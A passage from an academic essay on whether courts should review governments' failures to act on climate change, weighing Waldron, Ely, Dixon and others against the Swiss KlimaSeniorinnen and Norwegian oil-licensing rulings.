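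Tax law is also an imperfect comparison, because a tax judge applies a detailed statute that parliament can amend, whereas the Strasbourg judges were interpreting a short treaty article about private and family life. A case about whether a government has complied with its own climate statute is much more like a tax case, even though the underlying policy is just as interconnected. This suggests courts can manage considerable polycentricity when they have a clear text to apply and a legislature can correct their mistakes.

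### Waldron on who should decide

Fuller's objection would disappear if a court could somehow hear everyone and trace every effect. Waldron's would not. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argued that courts in a reasonably democratic society should not have the final say on whether legislation violates rights. He made four assumptions about that society:

- its democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, including a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage;
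- its courts are also in reasonably good order, and are independent and mostly unelected;
- most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights;
- they nevertheless disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what those rights require.

Waldron called the last assumption crucial. People disagree about whether a legislature's decision violates rights, so a rule that the decision stands unless it violates rights cannot resolve their dispute. A written bill of rights does not resolve it either, because its terms are so abstract that both sides can claim its support. Society therefore needs a way of deciding that people can accept even when they lose.

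He then compared legislatures and courts in two respects. He found no clear difference in the first, how likely each is to reach the right answer about rights. He argued that judges must spend much of their effort on precedent and the wording of texts, whereas legislators can discuss the moral question directly, as the House of Commons did when it debated abortion in 1966. He also pointed out that courts make serious mistakes, and that American courts once struck down about 170 labour laws.

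The other comparison concerns who is entitled to decide, regardless of the outcome. Waldron imagined a citizen who loses and asks, "Why them? Why not me?" If a legislature made the decision, one answer is that she had an equal vote in choosing its members. There is no comparable answer if nine judges made it. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, sometimes five to four, but they represent nobody, so the usual argument that majority voting treats people as equals does not apply to them. Waldron concluded that legislatures should decide, since courts have no clear advantage in reaching the right answers about rights and legislatures have a large advantage in fairness.

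He said explicitly that the argument fails if its assumptions do not hold. His main example was prejudice against a minority so isolated that it cannot form alliances with other voters. He added that even then, the case for courts depends on whether judges are less prejudiced. Older Swiss women are not such a minority, since they can vote and find allies. The assumption about democratic institutions is more doubtful for people not yet born, who cannot vote.

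### From striking down laws to declaring a failure

Waldron argued against what he called strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or strike it down. He contrasted it with weak review. In the United Kingdom, for example, a court can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force and the declaration does not bind even the parties to the case. Waldron said he respected one argument for weak review, which is that legislators may not notice that a law raises an issue of rights, so citizens need a way to alert them. He left aside review of the executive, because almost everyone accepts that officials must obey the law.

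According to *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism*, an article on European climate cases, people often see lawsuits that demand deeper emissions cuts as more of a problem for majority rule than lawsuits that enforce laws parliament has already passed.

By Waldron's definitions, a court does not exercise strong review when it only declares that a state has done too little, because the declaration leaves every statute in force. He also assumed a legislature that knows about the rights issue, has debated it and has voted. If parliament has never considered a danger, there is no vote for a court to override. Telling parliament that it has overlooked something is close to the kind of review he respected.

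The Swiss case is harder to classify, because voters had considered a stronger climate law and rejected it. The Strasbourg judgment also binds the state, unlike a British declaration of incompatibility. Waldron took account of how review works in practice, and counted Canada as having strong review because its legislatures rarely use their power to override many of the rights in the Canadian Charter. By the same reasoning, it matters that the Swiss parliament has no power to override the Strasbourg Court, even though the Court cannot strike down a Swiss law. Waldron also saw value in each society settling such disagreements within its own political system, which is a further reason for caution about an international court.

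A defender of the judgment could answer that Switzerland chose to be bound. *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism* notes that treaties limit later majorities, but also that national parliaments ratified them. Waldron considered a similar argument about bills of rights, which compares society to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. He replied that committing to a right does not commit people to one view of what it requires. Switzerland likewise committed itself to respect private life, but that does not show it agreed to draw up a carbon budget.

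The strength of Waldron's argument therefore depends on what the court orders. If a court tells a government to study a danger and publish the results, parliament can still decide what to do, and his argument gives little reason to object. But a court that orders a 50% cut in emissions by a fixed date has made the decision itself, and the argument applies almost as strongly as if the court had struck down a statute. The Swiss judgment falls between these cases because it required interim targets but set no percentage.

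### Breyer on seeing one hazard at a time

A government that devotes money and attention to one hazard has less for others. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a justice of the US Supreme Court, based *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) on this point. One of his examples was a New Hampshire waste dump from a case in his own court. Most of the clean-up was complete, but the parties were still fighting over another $9.3 million to burn the remaining soil. No children played at the site, because it was a swamp, and even without the burning they could have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning it would have raised this to 245 days.

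Breyer called this tunnel vision. He also criticised regulators for choosing their priorities almost at random, often in response to publicity, and for valuing lives very differently from one programme to another. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants who would compare risks across government and move resources where they would save the most lives.

Breyer was mainly criticising agencies and Congress, but the same faults are inherent in how courts work. Judges consider whichever hazard somebody sues over. If they order expensive protection against heat, they will probably never learn which road safety programme lost its funding as a result. They cannot move money from a small danger to a larger one, and different courts may reach inconsistent results.

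Breyer's argument is a good reason for judges not to decide how much a state should spend on a particular risk, but a weaker reason for them to ignore inaction altogether. His best-known examples involve spending too much on small risks, but a government that follows publicity will also neglect some large ones, and a lawsuit may bring a neglected risk to its attention. His solution also depends on officials comparing risks, which is easier when a court has required the government to assess a danger it had ignored.

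### Vermeule and deference to agencies

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Law's Abnegation* (2016) that American judges' own legal reasoning had gradually led them to give up authority to government agencies. He argued that when nobody can put a reliable probability on the possible outcomes, an agency still has to choose, even if it has no decisive reason to prefer one assumption to another. A judge who demands such a reason causes delay, because none exists. Vermeule thought judges should check only that the agency had a reason to act as it did, which can include the need to decide despite the uncertainty.

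He relied heavily on *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assume, when it licensed reactors, that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity into the environment. The Court said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judge Eicke's example of the 21-person expert review also supports the view that generalist judges have limited ability to assess such predictions.

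Later Supreme Court decisions fit Vermeule's argument about uncertainty better than his account of history. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but that case was about interpreting law. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court still told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental review should cover.

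Courts have less reason to defer to an agency that has never considered a risk, because it has not applied its expertise to the question. But apparent inaction is sometimes a decision. In "The Law of 'Not Now'" (2014), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defended agencies that postpone action because they need more information or have more urgent work. An agency that gives such a reason has used its judgement about priorities, and a court has grounds to respect it.

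Vermeule's own work suggests that a court in that situation can require an agency to decide on statutory grounds without dictating the decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, which the agency had based partly on considerations such as foreign policy. The Court held that the agency had to base its decision on the statutory question of whether the gases endanger public health or welfare, but did not say what it should conclude. Jody Freeman and Vermeule interpreted the ruling as an attempt to make the agency use its expertise.

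That approach worked because Congress had already created an agency and passed a statute that covered air pollutants. If a legislature has done neither, a court can only send the question back to the legislature, which raises Waldron's objection again. In the Swiss case, the judges could have deferred to the government's view that there was no established way to calculate a carbon budget. But that view was a reason for not making the calculation, not an expert's judgement of how much Switzerland could safely emit.

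## The case for judicial review of state inaction

Children and people not yet born will live with the results of today's climate policy for longest, but they cannot vote on it. Waldron's answer to a citizen who loses a political argument, that she had an equal vote, therefore does not work for them. The judges who ruled against Switzerland gave this as one reason for courts to be involved, and defenders of the judgment have based a broader argument on it.

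### How the majority described its role

The majority began with the limits of their role, writing that climate measures mostly require legislation and so depend on democratic decisions (§ 411). Judges "cannot replace or provide any substitute for" action by parliaments and governments (§ 412). Courts check that the other branches comply with the law, a role the majority called complementary to the democratic process.

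The judges then explained why they would still play some role. They said that governments around the world had recognised the danger but done too little about it, which made the threat to human rights worse (§ 413). They added that the risk of short-term interests prevailing over those of future generations, who have no vote, was further "justification for the possibility of judicial review" (§ 420).

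Calling the courts' role complementary settles little, because Judge Eicke also thought courts should check compliance with the law. He disagreed about how much the law required. The argument in § 420 is more substantial because it gives a reason to trust parliaments less on climate change than on most other subjects.

Future generations matter to that argument because their absence from the political process makes it more likely to go wrong. The argument does not give them any rights, and the majority said in the same paragraph that a state's duties under the Convention extend only to people alive now.

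### People who cannot vote

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) and his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should leave most choices about values to elected bodies, but step in when the political process itself is failing because people in power are shutting others out or a majority keeps ignoring a minority.

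One of the rulings this theory explains best concerned inaction. Tennessee's constitution required the state to redraw its electoral districts every ten years, but by the early 1960s it had not done so since 1901. The cities had grown, so a vote there counted for much less than a vote in the countryside. The legislators owed their seats to the old map and had little reason to change it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear the voters' complaint. Later rulings required districts of roughly equal population but left the choice of legislators to the voters.

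Kuh (2019) applies Ely's theory to climate change in *The Legitimacy of Judicial Climate Engagement*. She quotes his description of groups "to whose needs and wishes elected officials have no apparent interest in attending", and argues that it fits children and future generations. Voters pay for emissions cuts now, while most of the benefits go to other people later, after the politicians who made the decision have left office. Judges do not have to win elections, so they can take a longer view.

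However, a court cannot repair the political process on climate change the way it repaired Tennessee's. There, it could give city voters equal votes and leave the rest to politics. Because people who are not yet born cannot vote, a court has to work out what policies they would have won if they could, which means judging the outcome.

Critics of Ely made a more general version of this point. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) recount that he tried to explain many, if not most, beneficial rulings as procedural, leaving substantive political judgements to the people. Laurence Tribe and Ronald Dworkin, among others, replied that his approach relies on contested values as much as any other. A court can say that politics gives future people too little weight only if it has a view of how much weight they deserve.

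Economists face the same question when they choose a discount rate, the rate at which they reduce the value of future costs. Damage worth 100 francs in 50 years counts as about 23 francs today at a rate of 3% a year, and about 61 francs at 1%. A parliament that uses the higher rate may be short-sighted, or it may expect future people to be much richer. A judge cannot use Ely's theory to determine which is true.

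Kuh argues only that judges are likely to be somewhat better than politicians at weighing the interests of future generations, and she supports this with rulings from American states. In 2013, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a law that forced towns to accept oil and gas operations. According to the lead opinion, short terms of office reinforce a bias towards using up resources now.

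These rulings show that judges can take the future seriously, but they are weak support for the Swiss judgment. Pennsylvania's constitution says that the state's natural resources belong to all the people, "including generations yet to come", but the European Convention has no such provision. The Pennsylvania judges were also blocking a law, which is a more familiar task for a court than deciding what a missing law should contain.

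### Who speaks for future people

Future people have no more say in choosing judges or claimants than in electing a parliament. The members of KlimaSeniorinnen could vote, and they sued over dangers to themselves. The Court ruled that Switzerland had violated Article 8 in relation to them, not the future generations described in § 420.

Both groups benefit from lower emissions, but their interests differ. A woman in her seventies may gain more over the next ten years from cooler hospitals and better heat warnings, while someone born in 2070 may gain more from deep emissions cuts or from public investment that makes the country richer. A court cannot ask the person born in 2070 which of these they would prefer.

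*Representing Future Generations*, a book on climate change and the global legal order, uses the all-affected principle to argue that future people should have a representative. The principle holds that people should have a role in decisions that affect them. If future people count among those affected, someone has to speak for them when those decisions are made.

This is a good argument for having a representative, but it does not show that the representative should be a judge. In 2015, for example, Wales created by statute a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises and criticises public bodies but cannot overrule them. Parliament has a weaker claim to the final say because future people cannot vote, but this does not give that claim to a court. The case for judges therefore depends on Kuh's comparison of how well each institution looks after future people, the kind of evidence Waldron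 also asked for.

### Blind spots and inertia

Some failures of politics harm people who can vote. Rosalind Dixon, an Australian constitutional scholar, built on Ely's work in *Responsive Judicial Review* (2023), which argues that courts can counter three kinds of democratic failure:

- *monopoly power*, when those in office entrench themselves against competition;
- *blind spots*, when legislators overlook how their decisions affect people's rights;
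- *burdens of inertia*, when a legislature fails to act on something that the public supports.

Suppose most voters want stricter fire safety rules and no party opposes them, but other business always takes priority. A court that tells parliament to deal with the matter helps the majority get what it wants, so Waldron's objection has little force here.

Dixon's and Ely's theories support different parts of the Swiss judgment. The argument in § 420 follows Ely because it concerns people the majority may ignore. Dixon wants courts to make the constitutional system more responsive to the views of democratic majorities, so her theory helps claimants most when voters agree with them.

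Switzerland's parliament and voters had debated climate change for years, so the country had no blind spot about it in general. Voters had also rejected the law that contained a target for 2030, so the missing target was not a simple case of inertia. Dixon's theory fits the missing carbon budget better, because voters never rejected one and the government simply had not produced it. Her argument therefore gives clearer support to an order to calculate the budget than to an order to set steeper targets.

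Inertia can also be hard to recognise. *Uphill Responsive Constitutionalism* (Verdugo and López, 2026) examines Dixon's theory with particular attention to consensus. In a polarised country, a bill may stall because nobody has got round to it or because people disagree about it. A judge who mistakes disagreement for inertia takes one side of a political dispute.

A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, mentions a similar list by Stephen Gardbaum that includes the capture of politics by special interests. Kuh says this has happened with climate change, because fossil fuel companies funded campaigns that misled the public about the science. That argument is stronger in the United States than in Switzerland, where the government accepted the IPCC's findings.

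Dixon had earlier argued for judicial review that is broad but not final, and her book advises courts to choose their cases and timing carefully and to keep in mind the limits of their own capacity and legitimacy. Hickey is still suspicious of such theories in *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves in Neo-Elyian Clothing*. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who could find the right answer to any question of rights. Dixon rejects that picture, but Hickey fears that a judge with the power to diagnose democratic failures may end up with much the same authority as Hercules.

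### Two judges on what the Court decided

Síofra O'Leary, who presided over the Grand Chamber in the Swiss case, defended the judgment in a 2026 article after leaving the Court. She thought that many critics, and some supporters, had misunderstood it. In her account, the Court required "regulatory due diligence", meaning that a state must take reasonable care to regulate the danger, and left the means to elected bodies. She said the Court did not identify a new right or take on the role of enforcing the Paris Agreement. She added that fairness between generations had shaped the Court's approach to standing and to the state's duties, but was not an independent reason to create rights for people not yet born.

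That answers one of Eicke's complaints, that the Court was enforcing duties on behalf of people who may never exist. O'Leary conceded that the Court had innovated by letting associations sue and by recognising the interests of later generations. She also argued that subsidiarity supports rather than undermines judicial review. If national courts refuse to hear climate cases, more of those cases will reach Strasbourg without a national ruling, which subsidiarity is meant to avoid.

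Darian Pavli, a serving judge of the Court, was more open about how much was new. In Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026), he wrote that the Court had become the first international court to establish a right to protection from the effects of climate change. He also thought that the duty to reach net neutrality by around 2050 was close to an obligation to achieve a result. By contrast, a state can fulfil a duty of care and still miss the target. The words "in principle" may give poorer states extra time.

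Pavli's account seems closer to the text of the judgment, which gives states a goal and a rough date. That account also makes the duty harder to defend as a routine application of earlier cases.

He offered practical reasons for the two requirements that critics find most intrusive, interim targets and carbon budgets. Reaching net neutrality involves changing most of the economy, which a state is unlikely to manage at the last minute, so a government that accepts the goal for 2050 needs earlier targets. The world can also emit only a limited amount of carbon if it is to stay within the agreed temperature limits. Unless countries divide that amount in some way, their separate plans may add up to far too much.

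Both points are sound, but neither gives a number. Many paths lead to zero in 2050, and the requirement that national shares add up to a fixed total does not determine how large the Swiss share should be. Pavli listed each country's fair share among the questions the Court has yet to face.

Pavli also described claims that the Court has rejected since 2024. In *Fliegenschnee*, a case against Austria, it held that nobody has a Convention right to a particular set of measures, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. It has also turned away individuals who complained about Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway. Anyone who sues alone must show both intense exposure to the danger and a pressing need for protection that other reasonable measures do not meet. The four Swiss women failed this test partly because heat warnings and other precautions had reduced deaths. Pavli accepted that judicial policy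 partly influenced this high threshold, and thought that proper as long as other ways to seek redress remain open.

Pavli compared the rule for associations to class actions, in which many people, each harmed a little, sue together over the total harm. Like Eicke, he worried that Strasbourg might become a court of first instance if national law gives associations no access to court. Eicke saw this as a reason not to let associations sue in Strasbourg, whereas Pavli wanted national courts to admit them too.

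### Fifty-nine judges out of sixty

After the Swiss judgment, three courts besides O'Leary's own gave opinions on states' climate duties: the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice. She counted 60 European, Inter-American and international judges who had ruled on such questions and found that 59 agreed on the core legal issues.

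Judges from many legal traditions accepted that climate change affects human rights and that states have a legal duty to limit it. Their agreement is good evidence that Eicke's colleagues were not eccentric. A near-unanimous view among judges deserves weight on questions about the content of international law.

Agreement among judges is much weaker evidence about who should decide climate policy than about what the law says, because judges are experts on the law but have no special authority on how much power they should have. Similarly, if 59 out of 60 members of parliament said that parliaments should have the last word, that would not settle the question.

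The 59 judges agreed on less than the Swiss judgment requires. Only 17 of the 60 judges sat in the Swiss case. The others gave advisory opinions, which explain the law without ruling against a particular state. They did not have to decide whether an association could sue, how to treat a lost referendum or what a government should do next, the points on which the separation of powers mattered most. The other courts were also interpreting different treaties, so their opinions do not show that the majority read Article 8 correctly. Pavli also noted that the Strasbourg Court had arguably gone somewhat further than the advisory opinions, which mostly describe duties of care.

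### Where the argument would stop

Politicians neglect many long-term problems, including public debt, antibiotic resistance and nuclear waste storage, and advanced AI may be another. If short-sighted politics were enough to justify judicial review, courts could review policy on all of them. The Strasbourg majority treated short-sighted politics only as an additional reason for review where climate change already threatened an existing right. But in § 420 they did not explain how much weight this reason should have in other fields.

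Kuh argues that courts can treat climate change as a special case without setting a general precedent, because the stakes for later generations are unusually high and delay makes the harm worse and more expensive to prevent. She says this reduces the worry about a slippery slope only "to some extent", which seems right, since antibiotic resistance also gets worse with delay and can be hard to reverse.

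*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* bases its answer on earlier environmental cases of the European Court of Human Rights, which require harm to be severe, unusually intense, specific to the victim and close in time. It argues that the Court should not adopt a strong precautionary principle, which would require states to act against serious dangers even when the evidence is uncertain. It also argues that a state that took appropriate measures is not to blame for missing a target, and that judges should interpret state duties narrowly. These limits would exclude many speculative claims, but only while the Court follows its precedents, and the article treats the Court's ruling on associations in the Swiss case as a striking departure from them.

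Christina Eckes makes the most developed attempt to use democratic theory to set a limit on judicial review. In *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism*, she describes climate lawsuits as a way for people who disagree with the majority to be heard, and argues that courts in the cases she studied asked for no more climate protection than governments and legislatures had already agreed to. On this view, judges may enforce only the commitments a state has already made.

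This limit would stop a court from choosing its own climate goal, but courts can change what a promise means without expanding it. *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (Eckes, 2025) explains that judges have used non-enforceable norms and political commitments to interpret enforceable human rights. A goal that a government announced at a summit may then become enforceable in court, even though the government never agreed to that.

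Limiting courts to enforcing a state's own promises also weakens the argument from future generations. The most short-sighted government is one that promises nothing or leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States decided to do for a second time in January 2025. A court that only enforces commitments can do little about such a government, yet it can rule against a state that made ambitious promises. If judges protect future people by going beyond what the state promised, they give up that limit.

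Eckes also argues that courts do not have the last word, because politicians can still decide how to respond. This is true of the size of Switzerland's carbon budget and the choice of measures, but not of the duty itself, which the Swiss parliament cannot repeal.

She is candid that the limit may not last. As carbon budgets run out, she expects that courts may have to order more concrete measures, which would turn them into "counter-majoritarian actors". She makes a similar prediction about the reasons judges give. Borrowing from the legal scholar Sam Bookman, she distinguishes three:

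- the *liberal-conservative* reason is that climate cases fit within existing law;
- the *technocratic* reason is that the subject needs more expertise than voters have;
- the *transformative* reason is that the crisis calls for fundamental change, for which a constitution can provide the framework.

The liberal-conservative reason limits judges most, because they have to show that their ruling follows from existing law. Eckes shows the weakness of the technocratic reason when she criticises the Brussels Court of Appeal for stating that science supports a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C as a reasonable aim. Scientists can say which emissions lead to a 50% chance and which to a 67% chance, but choosing between them is a value judgement. The transformative reason limits judges least, and Eckes expects it to become more common.

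Her strongest argument, which does not depend on promises, is that a healthy environment is a precondition for many other rights and for democracy itself. She cites Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which reasoned that weak climate action before 2030 would force drastic restrictions on freedom afterwards. A court that stops one parliament from using up the options of later ones protects democratic choice in the long run.

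This gives a narrower test than short-sightedness, because most neglected problems do not threaten the conditions for self-government. Underfunded pensions, for instance, leave later voters poorer but still able to choose. However, to apply the test, a court must judge how grave and how likely a danger is. On climate change it can rely on the IPCC, whose findings governments have endorsed. Where experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible, the judges would have to take a side, and the objection from competence would apply again.

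Eckes adds that a court is not neutral when it refuses to hear a case, because its refusal leaves the existing policy in place and the claimants without a remedy. She is right about the effect, but voters remain free to change that policy. Her argument is strongest against courts that refuse to examine the matter at all, as the Swiss courts did. It does not show that a court that hears the case must set targets, since the court could instead require the government to examine the danger and explain its choice.

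## A middle position: reviewing how governments decide

A court can examine how a government chose its policy on a danger while leaving the choice to the government. It can require officials to assess the risk, publish the evidence, consult the public, give reasons and defend those reasons before a judge. Lawyers call this process-based review. Some critics of the Swiss judgment, including Judge Eicke, would accept at least a modest version of it.

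### What Eicke would have accepted

Eicke would have accepted, "at a push" (§ 68), a procedural finding under Article 8. That finding concerned access to a court and to the information people need to take part in making climate policy and to check that the authorities carry it out.

Such a ruling avoids much of what he objected to. A judge can see that the government withheld a study without knowing how fast Switzerland should cut emissions. Voters keep all their options and know more about each one.

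But Eicke's wording is narrow. A right to information helps little if the government has never studied the danger. In *Hatton*, the Heathrow case he cited in favour of deference, the Court went further and said that governments must carry out appropriate investigations and studies before deciding complex environmental questions. In October 2025 it applied that idea to climate change, in a case about Norwegian oil.

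### Oil licences in the Barents Sea

Norway controls offshore oil in three stages. Parliament opens an area of sea after a broad assessment of the likely effects. The energy ministry then licenses companies to explore. A company that finds enough oil must get the ministry to approve a development plan before extracting any, and this normally requires a new environmental impact assessment.

On 10 June 2016 the ministry awarded ten licences in the Barents Sea to thirteen companies. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth sued that October. One of their main complaints was that nobody had assessed what burning the oil and gas would do to the climate. The ministry's assessment, made before parliament opened the south-east Barents Sea in 2013, drew on 24 studies and forecast the emissions from production. It did not cover emissions from burning the oil and gas abroad, which make up about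 95% of the greenhouse gases from Norwegian petroleum.

The Norwegian Supreme Court upheld the licences in December 2020 by eleven votes to four. The majority reasoned that nobody yet knew whether there was oil to extract, that extraction could not begin before 2030, and that the ministry could assess the emissions when a company applied to develop a field. Justice Webster, writing for the dissenters, thought the assessment had to come before parliament opened the area. She doubted that an earlier assessment would have changed the political outcome, but she wanted judges to enforce the rule strictly because Norway's constitution gives citizens a right to know the environmental effects of planned activities.

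The organisations and six young Norwegians then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, where a chamber of seven judges decided *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* on 28 October 2025. The judges rejected the individuals' complaints but heard the organisations' complaints. They considered only Norway's procedural duties, not whether the country should be producing oil at all.

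They held in § 318 that a state must carry out an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment before it authorises an activity that may expose people to serious harm from climate change. It must do so in good faith and use the best available science. For petroleum production, § 319 sets three minimum requirements:

- the assessment must quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad;
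- the authorities must assess whether the project is compatible with their national and international duties on climate change;
- the public must have an informed say while all options are still open.

Norway's process before 2016 did not meet this standard, and the judges agreed with the applicants that it was "not fully comprehensive" (§ 330). But they unanimously found that Norway had not violated Article 8, because it could still correct the omission before anyone extracted oil. An exploration licence did not entitle a company to approval of its development plan.

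The judges gave three reasons for trusting the later stage (§ 334). The Norwegian Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse a plan if the climate and environment require it. The EFTA Court, which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, had said that national courts must remedy a missing assessment. The Norwegian government had promised to assess combustion emissions whenever it considered a new plan.

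The companies found nothing profitable and gave back all ten of these licences, so the later assessment never took place. This supports the Norwegian majority's point that a precise forecast in 2013 would have been largely guesswork. Justice Webster answered that a rough analysis of several scenarios would have been enough.

Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, criticised the judges for accepting a "fix it later" logic. By the last stage, a company has found the oil and is ready to extract it, so refusal costs more. They also pointed out that the judges repeated only half of the Swiss judgment's rule on discretion, mentioning the wide margin over means but not the narrow one over goals. This allowed the judges to treat oil licensing purely as a question of means.

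There was already evidence that the last stage might not work. The ministry could waive the assessment, and it had apparently approved several fields without considering combustion emissions. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that widespread waivers could "completely undermine" the purpose of an assessment (§ 332) but found no structural problem in the Norwegian system (§ 336).

### The later assessment in practice

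When the Strasbourg judges ruled, the same two organisations were already challenging the approval of the Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil developments in the North Sea. Svendsen and Johansen (2026), in *The Consequences of Insufficient EIA in Europe*, describe this as a move from attacking licensing policy to particular projects. The organisations won in the Oslo District Court in January 2024 and again on appeal in November 2025. The appeal judges found that the state had not adequately assessed the emissions from burning the fuel, their cumulative effect or their compatibility with the remaining carbon budget.

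The judgment in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* became final on 28 January 2026. On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian Supreme Court held that the approvals for all three oil fields were invalid. National judges therefore enforced the later assessment on which the European Court of Human Rights had relied, but by then Breidablikk and Tyrving were already producing oil, and Yggdrasil was due to start in 2027.

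The ruling did not stop production. Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Three Offshore Oilfield Approvals* (2026) reports that the judges said the oil companies were not parties to the case and their permits did not automatically lapse. The ministry has to examine the plans again, but it can hardly consult the public "when all options are still open" about a field that is already operating.

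### No right to a particular measure

This approach also limits what people can demand through the courts. *Fliegenschnee v. Austria* held that nobody has a Convention right to a ban on fossil fuel sales. Judge Pavli, writing on Verfassungsblog, traces that ruling to the Swiss judgment's focus on a state's overall progress in cutting emissions.

Together with the Norwegian case, this means that people can require a state to assess an oil field before approving it, but not to ban oil. This combination suits the separation of powers well, but it offers less to someone whose government has no good reason for refusing their request for protection. American courts have developed a remedy for such refusals.

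### The American duty to give reasons

*Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case about greenhouse gases from new cars, grew out of a petition that campaign groups sent to the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999. When the agency denied the petition in 2003, it turned its inaction into a decision with stated reasons, which judges could review. The Swiss women tried a similar approach with their 2016 request, but the Swiss courts never reviewed its substance.

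The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agency could avoid regulating only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

In December 2007, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and officials there declined to open the email. The agency adopted its endangerment finding only in December 2009, under a new president. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for new vehicles once it decides that their emissions endanger the public, and the first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010.

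The agency repealed the finding in February 2026. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, it argued mainly that the Act gives it no power to regulate emissions on the basis of their effect on the global climate. The court's order thus led to a policy that lasted sixteen years before another elected administration reversed it. This should reassure people who worry about judges displacing voters. It also shows that a right to a reasoned answer gives people at risk from climate change little lasting protection, although they can ask a court to review the reasons for the repeal too.

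*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits such suits. A federal agency had a statutory duty to keep certain land in Utah suitable for preservation as wilderness. An environmental group sued, arguing that the agency was failing to protect the land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that judges can compel an agency to act only if it has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires.

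The justices gave an example from telecommunications, where Congress had ordered a regulator to issue certain rules within six months. If the regulator had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue the rules promptly, but could not have dictated their content. A judge enforcing a general duty to protect wilderness, by contrast, would have to supervise the agency's daily work.

Under this rule, a complaint that a government's climate policy is too weak would fail, while a complaint that it had not published a carbon budget could succeed only if a statute required one. The American approach therefore gives judges a clear limit but makes their review depend on what the legislature has already enacted.

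The duty in the Norwegian case comes from a human right, so it does not need a statute of that kind. But it depends on an authorisation, because the state must make its assessment before it permits a dangerous activity. Where companies need no permission, as in most countries for training AI models, a court has no approval to annul. A claimant would have to argue that the state should have required permission, which is a claim about the content of the law.

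### Studying a danger and carrying on

Critics who want courts to do more object that a government can satisfy process-based review by writing a better report. Norway's experience partly supports this objection. The government had argued that it could repair any procedural fault while production continued. After the ruling, the energy minister, Terje Aasland, welcomed the clearer requirements and promised to follow them in a new assessment (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). Norway's News in English headlined its 2026 report *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry*.

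The law professor Christina Voigt told Tveitdal (2026), in *Jussprofessor*, that with more thorough assessments it is now wholly uncertain whether the state will approve new fields. Future projects will test this better than the three in the lawsuit, because the ministry can reject a planned field without closing a working one, and it will have to consider the emissions figures when it decides. Process-based review can stop an activity if it comes early enough. In 1985, for example, an American appeals court upheld an order blocking a release of genetically engineered bacteria until officials had properly assessed it.

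The consequences of the study depend mostly on the surrounding law. In the United States, a finding of danger triggered a duty to regulate. In Norway, the authorities must refuse a project that is incompatible with the constitutional right to a healthy environment. But when parliament has endorsed a decision, the courts will intervene only if parliament has grossly neglected its duties. A Norwegian government with parliament's support could therefore probably publish an alarming assessment and still approve the project.

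For someone who thinks elected politicians should make these choices, that is how the system ought to work. It is much less satisfactory if the danger threatens people's rights. A state that honestly reports its decision not to protect people from heatwaves still leaves them unprotected. The Strasbourg judges distinguished Norway's procedural duties from the substantive duties in the Swiss case, so they did not say that good procedure is always enough. Process-based review therefore does not resolve Eicke's disagreement with the majority when a government has studied a grave danger and knowingly does little about it.

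### When an assessment is good enough

Others make the opposite objection, that judges who decide whether an assessment is adequate end up deciding policy after all. The Norwegian ruling of November 2026 shows how this can happen. According to the Supreme Court's own summary, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (Høyesterett, 2026), all eleven judges agreed that a European Union directive requires the state to assess combustion emissions before it approves a petroleum field. They also required the state to estimate the effect on global warming.

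The judges then split six to five on how much the assessment must include. The majority held that it must cover the total emissions from the field in question and from other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf. This is formally a point of procedure, but it affects how large the project's effect appears, because a single field will always seem to change global temperature very little, while the whole shelf will not.

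A similar choice arises between gross and net emissions. If Norway produced less oil, other countries might produce more, so the net effect of a new field is smaller than the emissions from burning its oil. How much smaller depends on contested forecasts of the oil market. In 2020 the Norwegian Supreme Court called the calculation complicated and controversial. Requiring the gross figure avoids that dispute, and the government can still publish its estimate of the net effect.

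The requirement in § 319 to check a project against the state's climate duties involves more policy judgment, because a ministry cannot say whether a field fits those duties without some view of how much Norway may still emit or export. If judges examine that view closely, they face the same problem as when a state sets itself a generous carbon budget. They can avoid that problem by checking only that the ministry addressed the question and dealt with the main evidence against its answer.

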